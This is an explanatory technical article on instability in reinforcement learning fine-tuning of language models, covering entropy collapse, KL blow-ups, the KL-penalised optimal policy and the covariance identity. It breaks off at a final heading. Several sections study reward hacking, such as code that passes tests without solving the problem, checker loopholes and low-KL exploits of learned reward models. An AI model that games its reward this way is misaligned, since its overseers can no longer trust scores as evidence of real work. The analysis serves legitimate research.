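# Entropy Collapse, KL Blow-ups and Policy Instability in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models

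## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning works and how it becomes unstable

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from that distribution. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then usually to imitate good answers. During reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training software changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this setting researchers call the model the *policy*.

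Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, such as by comparing a final number with the known solution or running tests on code.

In both kinds of training, the policy's answers can lose their variety until repeated samples hardly differ, the policy can drift very far from the model it started as, and the reward can jump, or crash and stay down. A policy can also earn a high reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The engineer should repair the reward if a run's collapse is a form of reward hacking, but a better reward may change nothing if the two are separate faults.

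### One training step

The two most widely used algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that needs less compute. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives both from the goal of maximising the expected reward of the policy's outputs. Both algorithms run the same loop.

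Each step begins with a saved copy of the current policy, called the *old policy*, which generates answers to a set of prompts. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers to each of 512 prompts per round in its experiments on mathematics and code. A reward model or a checking program then scores every answer.

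A raw score makes a poor guide for an update, because a full mark means little on a question that the policy always gets right. Training therefore uses the *advantage*, meaning how much better an answer scored than expected. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to supply the expectation. GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer with its siblings. For $G$ answers to the same prompt with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$,

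$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_G$ its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer inherits that answer's advantage.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, the formula gives 0/0, so implementations set the advantage to zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens more often as the policy's answers become more alike. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected reward variance of a group of $g$ answers as $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Dividing by $\sigma_G$ rescales any nonzero variance, so the learning signal is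 lost mainly in groups with zero variance. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical rewards when $p$ is 50%, but about 92% do when $p$ is 99%.

The software then takes several small gradient steps on the same batch. After the first of them the current policy $\pi_\theta$ no longer matches the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the data, so each token carries an *importance ratio*, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one:

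$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$. The full GRPO objective, which the software maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

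The part with the minimum is the *clipped objective*, which GRPO takes from PPO. Lambert (2026) goes through it case by case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$, the value Cui and colleagues used, and the old policy generated a token with probability 0.10. If the token's answer did well, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12 but no further. If the answer did badly, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.08. In all other cases the token gets an ordinary update, including when its probability has moved in the wrong direction.

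Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but it doesn't limit how far the probability can move. All tokens share the same weights, so updates aimed at other tokens can still carry this token past 0.12. On the first gradient step, every ratio should be 1, so clipping should have no effect. But Lambert points out that the software that generates text and the software that computes updates can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, a fault called training-inference mismatch.

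The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the starting point of training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO includes it in the objective, as above. Many recipes for reasoning models leave it out. Cui and colleagues set its coefficient to zero by default, and DAPO, a widely cited variant of GRPO, drops it on the grounds that long reasoning training should move the policy far from its starting point.

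### Entropy and KL divergence, worked through

*Policy entropy* measures how uncertain the next-token distribution is, averaged over the positions in the sampled answers. At a single position it is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model at the same position is

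$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and three things that training might do to the distribution.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Policy settled on A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
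| Policy settled on C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1.48 |
| Policy with A and C swapped | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.27 |

For the policy settled on A, the entropy is $-(0.98\ln 0.98+2\times 0.01\ln 0.01)\approx 0.11$. Its KL divergence is $0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.50}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.30}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}\approx 0.60$.

Entropy collapse and runaway drift from the reference model can each occur without the other. Swapping the probabilities of A and C moves the policy away from the reference model without changing its entropy. A policy that puts all its probability on A, the reference model's most likely token, has zero entropy, but its KL divergence is only $\ln(1/0.5)=0.69$. If the policy instead puts all its probability on a token to which the reference model assigned a one-in-a-million chance, the KL divergence is 13.8.

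Because real vocabularies are large, training software often estimates KL from the sampled tokens alone. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual GRPO estimate as $\hat\rho-\log\hat\rho-1$, where $\hat\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. For the policy settled on A, this estimate is 0.18 whenever the sampler draws A and 25.6 on the one draw in a hundred that yields B. The estimate is correct on average, but individual values vary widely, so a single spike on a KL plot may only reflect an unlikely token.

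The current policy's KL divergence can be measured from the policy that sampled the answers or from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that the sampling policy lags the current one. This old policy is updated every round, while the reference model stays fixed. If a token's probability rises by the full 20% in each of ten rounds, the change in each round is small, but the token ends up 6.2 times as probable as at the start. Divergence from the old policy can therefore stay small throughout a run while divergence from the reference model climbs. Some recipes penalise the first quantity instead of the second, and both are called "KL" in logs and papers. From here on, KL means divergence from the reference model unless the text says otherwise.

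### What the failures look like on the curves

An engineer follows a run through a handful of plots: reward, accuracy on held-out questions, entropy, KL, answer length.

*Entropy collapse* is a fall of policy entropy towards zero. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy or KL term, and saw the same pattern each time. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy then levelled off. Collapse can be hard to notice. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small runs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, in a run that still looked healthy after the policy had stopped improving.

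A fall in entropy is not always a fault, because a policy that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a run as collapsed only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. That is a sensible rule for deciding when to intervene, but it makes the stalled reward part of the definition of collapse, and whether low entropy causes the stall still has to be tested. Verma describes entropy collapse and vanishing advantages as one failure measured in two ways. That seems too strong, because eight wrong answers that are all worded differently produce zero advantage even though entropy is high.

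Entropy can also rise sharply. Verma's team added a bonus for uncertainty to keep entropy from falling, and found that a large bonus produced incoherent output. Entropy can rise without such a bonus too. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters as agents and reports that entropy stayed moderate early on, then jumped after the reward had levelled off. On a web-shopping task, one model's reward dropped abruptly after the jump in entropy.

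A *KL blow-up* is a rapid, uncontrolled rise in the policy's divergence from the reference model. The level of divergence alone is not very informative, because a policy trained without a KL penalty is expected to move away from the reference model. A steep upward turn in the KL curve is the warning sign. Lambert notes that a very large value can simply mean a bug or a broken model.

*Reward spikes* take three forms. A sudden rise may mean that the policy has learned something or that it has found an exploit, and the reward curve looks the same either way. A sudden drop suggests a damaging update. Oscillation means that the policy repeatedly loses and regains the same improvements. *Training collapse* is a sharp fall in reward or test accuracy that does not reverse.

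Some of these shapes can appear by chance when the test is small. Verma calculates that when accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points in either direction on 36 questions, compared with 4.4 points on 500. A ten-point drop on the smaller test is within that margin, so it isn't reliable evidence that the model got worse.

### Four ways reward hacking could relate to instability

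Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers train on a *proxy reward* and judge the result by a *gold reward*, which is a better measure. When a model hacks the reward, the proxy rises while the gold reward stalls or falls, a pattern Lambert discusses as over-optimisation. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma notes that the reward alone can't show that it is being exploited, so detecting a hack requires a second measurement or a look at the answers.

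This definition does not involve entropy or KL, and the curves in the previous section can have the same shapes with or without a gap between proxy and gold reward. That leaves four possible relations.

Collapse and reward hacking could be the same thing. This possibility makes the strongest prediction of the four, that every collapse is a case of unearned reward. A single well-documented collapse under a reward that nobody can game would refute it. Counting every unintended effect of training as a hack would avoid that refutation, but the disagreement would then be about the definition of "hack".

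Reward hacking could cause instability, or the reverse. An exploit may consist of strange text that the reference model would almost never write, so adopting it raises KL and reduces variety. In that case, closing the loophole without changing the optimiser should cure the instability. Alternatively, an unstable policy could drift so far from ordinary text that it reaches answers on which the reward model has had no training and gives inflated scores. Shen and colleagues say that hacking gets worse as the policy diverges from the reference model, and they call the KL penalty the standard bound on it. In this case, stabilising the optimiser should prevent the hack even if the loophole stays open. Timing helps distinguish the two directions but cannot prove either, since a third factor may affect one curve sooner than the other.

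That third factor would cause both problems. The obvious candidate is too much optimisation pressure, meaning a high learning rate, too many steps or a weak penalty. If so, changing that pressure should make both problems better or worse together, while fixing the reward would remove the hacking but not the collapse.

Reward hacking and collapse may also be unrelated, and appear in the same run only because long runs give both time to develop. If so, among runs of similar length and settings, those with reward hacking should collapse about as often as those without it.

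Different instabilities may have different causes. Many proposed causes of entropy collapse involve no flaw in the reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from PPO's clipping, geometric effects of the model's architecture and the dynamics of training, and proposes another, the accumulation of variance over long runs. A KL blow-up in RLHF might have a quite different origin.

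### Rewards that nobody can game

The cleanest test is to make reward hacking impossible and see whether the instability still appears. Researchers have three ways to do this, some better than others.

In a toy task, the reward can match the goal exactly. Suppose a policy chooses among three buttons with payoffs set by the experimenter, and the only goal is to maximize the payoff. The policy can't hack the reward, because the reward is the goal. This doesn't necessarily carry over to a language model, where the reward may differ from the goal.

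A random reward works on a real language model. The software flips a coin for every answer and ignores the text, so no behaviour can raise the expected score. The mathematics is helpful here. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

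The gradient of an answer's log-probability averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy, and this remains true when it is multiplied by an advantage unrelated to the answer. Individual updates will still change the policy at random, but any systematic change must come from some other part of the update, such as the clipping.

Answer-checked mathematics is the usual choice and the weakest of the three. Cui and colleagues chose verifiable tasks "to avoid reward hacking", and these are a large improvement on a learned reward model. Still, a checker that checks only the final number gives full marks to a lucky guess or to a solution in which two mistakes cancel. Shen and colleagues warn of format, length and test-case loopholes in rule-based checkers. A familiar example is code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This reward is therefore almost impossible to game if the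 goal is correct final answers, but easier to game if the goal is sound reasoning. A collapse under it is good evidence that collapse and reward hacking are not the same thing, provided that somebody has read the answers.

To test whether an imperfect reward alone explains a collapse, researchers can train two models with the same reward, data and starting weights, and change one other thing. Both runs then have the same reward loopholes, so if only one collapses, the changed element must have contributed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a small example from controlled experiments that train models from scratch. Its GRPO baseline includes a KL penalty towards the policy that sampled the data. When the only reward is a sparse one at the end of each answer, GRPO stays stable with a penalty coefficient of 0.04, but without the penalty it collapses and its error rises over training.

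Such a comparison can still mislead if there is a loophole that only the run with the higher learning rate gets far enough to reach. The learning rate does matter in that case, but the collapse still happened through reward hacking. To rule this out, the experimenter has to check the collapsing run against a gold measure or read its answers from around when the curves turned. One pair of runs is also weak evidence, since Lambert reports that the random seed alone can meaningfully affect the final model.

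## What the training objective predicts even when the reward is correct

We can work out on paper which policy a perfect optimiser of the training objective would reach if the reward were exactly right. If that policy gives nearly the same answer every time, a trained model's lack of variety is not evidence of reward hacking.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, let $y$ be a complete answer and $R(y)$ its reward. The KL-penalised objective is

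$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Entropy and KL here refer to whole answers rather than single tokens. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states the usual assumptions: a finite set of answers, a bounded reward, and a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find the best policy by rewriting the objective. Define

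$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

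Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | Best policy: A, B | Ratio A:B | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.60, 0.30 | 2:1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 2:1 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.84, 0.16 | 5.4:1 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.01 | 0.99998, 0.00002 | 44,000:1 | 0.0003 | 0.51 |

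When A and B are both right, the best policy nearly eliminates C and keeps A and B at 2:1. When B is slightly worse than A, the ratio grows to 5.4:1, and weakening the penalty tenfold raises it to about 44,000:1. The rewards are correct by assumption, so the policy has lost nearly all its variety without exploiting any error in them.

Entropy doesn't always fall. If the reference model puts 90% on a wrong answer and 5% on each of two right ones, its entropy is 0.39 nats. The best policy under a right-or-wrong reward and a weak KL penalty splits almost evenly between the two right answers, which raises entropy to about 0.69 nats. In general, the best policy under this kind of reward and penalty is close to the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out. If a trained policy is less varied than this filtered reference, something other than the penalised objective must have reduced its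 variety.

The formula also limits drift from the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy's KL rises towards $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the reference model's total probability of giving a top-scoring answer. For a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, the limit is 2.3 nats for the whole answer, so the objective doesn't explain a KL blow-up on problems that the model could already sometimes solve. With a learned reward, the limit can be hundreds of nats, because the top-scoring text may be text the reference model would almost never write. If a recipe drops the penalty, the objective sets no limit, because a policy that always gives the rarest right answer scores as well as any other policy that is always right.

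### Small differences in reward, large differences in probability

Dividing $\pi^*(y_1)$ by $\pi^*(y_2)$ cancels $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this equation as the basis for their claim about mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one kind of answer. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1, then with $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, $\beta$ drops out of the equation and the two answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

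The penalty does matter when the rarer answer has the higher reward. In a toy problem with 100 tokens, one group of tokens earned a reward of 0.75 and had a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while another earned 1.0 and had −5.95. According to the equation, the preference should switch from the first group to the second when $\beta$ falls below $0.25/1.90\approx0.132$, and the observed switch was between 0.15 and 0.10.

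A common explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is "reverse" KL, measured from the policy to the reference model. Lambert sets out the standard intuition that reverse KL can settle on a single high-reward mode, whereas forward KL, measured the other way, spreads probability over everything the target contains. On that view, a forward penalty should protect variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy would then be

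$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. For the last row of the table, this formula gives A about 34 times the probability of B, rather than 44,000 times. That is far gentler, but A still ends up with 97% of the probability.

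They also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured before this training. Always answering 1 ignores the instruction to choose at random, but it isn't reward hacking, because a mixture of 1s and 2s would have scored just as well.

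These runs also lost more variety than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that settled on 2 did not reach the optimum. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to the objective, regardless of the algorithm used to optimise it. The number task suggests that sampling noise or the update rule also contributed.

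The proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes only the rewards. For every answer $y$ above a quality threshold, it replaces the reward with

$$R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $z$ is the good answer with the highest reference probability. In the second row of the table, this raises B's reward from 1 to 1.07, which is just enough to make A and B equally likely. Many MARA runs on the number task kept a nearly even mix of 1s and 2s. The evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. There, the average number of distinct answers in ten samples was 4.01 for the untrained model, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.62 for the better MARA variant, with standard errors of about 0.25. By that measure, GRPO had hardly reduced variety in the first place.

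### Collapse from maximising expected reward

Many recipes for reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, so the effects of training without it matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising average reward makes a policy converge on one outcome even when several are equally good.

Their model leaves out language altogether. A policy chooses among a few outcomes with probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and training moves the scores $z_i$ along the exact gradient of the expected reward. With $a_i=r_i-\bar r$ as the advantage of outcome $i$ over the current average, the gradient for $z_i$ is $p_i a_i$, so

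$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy samples outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one receives the larger total update. This makes it even more common, so its next update is larger still.

In the three-answer example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and receive rewards of 1, 1 and 0, with no KL penalty. Solving the equations shows that the ratio of A to B grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time C has fallen to 1%, and to about 10:1 when C is at 0.1%. Under a KL penalty, the best policy would keep the ratio at 2:1. The growth has no upper limit, but it slows down because the advantage of A and B equals C's remaining probability. Each further tenfold fall in C takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. If C started at zero, every advantage would be zero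 and the probabilities would not change.

A KL penalty adds its own term to the gradient, and $\pi^*$ is the only policy that gives every answer nonzero probability and makes the combined gradient zero. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call the collapse inevitable and write that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL regularisation. They later describe the penalty more accurately, as opposing the pressure towards collapse.

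Their claim that an early leader can't be overtaken also fails when rewards differ. Suppose a common answer earns 0.9 and a rare one earns 1. The common answer's probability may grow faster at first, at the expense of wrong answers. Once the average reward passes 0.9, the common answer's advantage turns negative and the rare answer gains on it. In real training, the policy may never sample the rare answer, so it can remain stuck on the common one.

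In a small grid experiment, two end points gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but later reached the first almost every time. Inverse probability scaling (IPS), the proposed correction, divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the sampled group. With IPS, the policy continued to reach both end points.

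They then trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations. The checker compared each hypothesis with a complete list of valid ones, which leaves little room for gaming. After GRPO training, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid hypotheses about causal graphs, 32% of those about three-dimensional structures and 9.5% of those about Boolean expressions. After IPS training, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%. All of these runs included a KL penalty. The results table lists only trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed and how much the model lacked from the start. FlowRL, which is designed to match the distribution of rewards, did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks, so choosing a varied target is evidently not enough if training doesn't reach it.

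### Why a possible answer may never appear

One published theorem seems to rule out all of this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) derives the same $\pi^*$. Because an exponential is always positive, the best policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The paper titles this corollary "Avoidance of Mode Collapse".

The proof is sound, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. In the last row of the table, B keeps a probability of about one in 44,000, so a group of eight sampled answers would contain it about once in 5,500 visits to the prompt. At a probability of one in $10^{43}$, it would never appear in practice. Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates on the best-scoring actions as the penalty coefficient approaches zero, and that the existence of such a policy doesn't mean gradient-based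 training will find it.

An entropy bonus makes the alternatives more likely, but it can also make wrong answers more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength $\eta$ alongside the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}e^{R/(\beta+\eta)}$. In the third row of the table, setting both coefficients to 0.1 reduces the ratio of A to B from 5.4:1 to 2.3:1, but raises the probability of the wrong answer C from about six in a million to 0.2%.

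### High proxy reward at small KL

Reward hacking can also occur with very little drift. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. In their analysis, whether a small KL divergence guarantees that a high $U$ reflects a high $V$ depends on how often extreme errors occur.

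A *heavy-tailed* quantity takes extreme values more often than any exponential curve would allow. Formally, $e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)$ goes to infinity for every $s>0$. In the proof, a policy copies the reference model except that it raises the chance of a reward above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, at a KL cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

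Take $c=10$ and compare a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with an exponential one.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, tail $t^{-3}$ (nats) | KL cost, tail $e^{-t}$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy-tailed reward, the policy can achieve the same gain in average reward with almost no KL. If the true value is light-tailed, its average can't move far from the reference model's at such a small KL. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value barely changes. The formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't prevent this, because $Z$ is infinite when the reward is heavy-tailed, so no best policy exists.

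The language-model version of the theorem requires only that the model generates text by appending tokens and that the reward depends on the finished text. Both conditions fit RLHF well. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

The doubtful assumption is that rewards are heavy-tailed. A model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues argue that the result still matters in practice if rewards get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to that maximum. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

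Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would incur 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, which is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in this reward model. However, these 2024 tests cover only two reward models and a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and a light-tailed total reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

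Light tails alone do not make a reward safe. The paper's theorem that weakening the penalty brings unlimited true value also assumes that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has no upper limit. Independence probably fails in practice. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. Selecting for very high scores then picks out mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, so the true value of the selected answers is no better than average.

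The theorem shows only that low-KL hacking policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1.

A policy can learn an ordinary exploit without heavy tails or runaway drift. Suppose the reference model already uses the exploit in 1% of its answers, and training raises that to 99% while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is then 4.5 nats per answer, or 0.0045 nats per token for 1,000-token answers. The policy now hacks the reward almost every time, and its KL curve can level off at that value.

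## Why entropy falls from one update to the next

Training would end at the best policy if it reached its goal, but entropy usually falls long before then. A short calculation predicts whether entropy will rise or fall at each update. Cui and colleagues, adapting a proof from earlier work by Liu, showed that the change depends on how likely each token already is and how large its advantage is, whether or not that advantage is accurate.

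### The covariance identity

At one position in an answer, the model gives every token $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Raising one logit changes the entropy at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\Big(\log\pi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}[\log\pi(b)]\Big).$$

The bracket compares the token's log-probability with the average. It is positive for likely tokens, so raising their logits lowers entropy. If an update changes every logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, adding up the effects gives

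$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

Entropy falls when the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits is positive, meaning that training tends to raise the logits of tokens that were already likely.

The remaining step is to replace the logit change with the advantage $A(a)$. The natural policy gradient, an algorithm that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, raises each logit by $\alpha A(a)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. This gives

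$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big).$$

Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it needs too much computation. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by $\alpha\,\pi(a)A(a)$, so the covariance contains $\pi(a)A(a)$ instead of $A(a)$. The extra factor $\pi(a)$ also appears in the model of Sinha and colleagues. The natural gradient lacks this factor, so under it the probabilities of equally good answers stay in their original ratio.

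Both versions assume a *tabular* softmax, in which every logit at every position is a separate adjustable number. They also assume that the step is small enough for a first-order approximation and that clipping is inactive. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which repeats the derivation, adds the condition that the advantages average zero over the policy's choices at that position.

### Two tokens, worked through

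Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. The correct token receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. The table shows one natural-gradient update with a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes easy to see.

| Correct token | Advantages (likely, rare) | Covariance | New probabilities | Entropy predicted by the identity | Actual entropy |
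|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely one | +0.1, −0.9 | +0.20 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rare one | −0.1, +0.9 | −0.20 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

If the likely token is correct, entropy roughly halves. The reward is accurate and the policy has improved, so the fall is not a sign that the policy is gaming the reward. If the rare token is correct, entropy rises at first, reaching 0.69 nats after the second update, when the probabilities are close to an even split. After five updates it has fallen to 0.22 nats, below where it started.

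Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, turned the calculation into a rule for a single token. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if it is below. Lowering the logit has the opposite effects. Entropy can therefore fall even when the policy is wrong more often than right. If the correct token has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, the threshold is 17%, so raising the correct token's logit lowers entropy.

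*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates into four groups by whether they reward or penalise a token and whether that token is likely or unlikely. Rewarding likely tokens or penalising unlikely ones lowers entropy, while rewarding unlikely tokens or penalising likely ones raises it. Strengthening or weakening each group during training changed entropy broadly as predicted.

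In the first row of the table, penalising the rare wrong token accounts for about 90% of the expected fall in entropy from an ordinary-gradient update. Real runs show a different balance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and recorded an entropy of 0.038 nats with standard GRPO, 0.028 when training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 2.18 when training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. A likely explanation is that wrong answers also consist mostly of high-probability tokens, because the policy samples those most often, so penalising a whole wrong answer mainly flattens the distribution.

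### How closely the covariance tracks entropy

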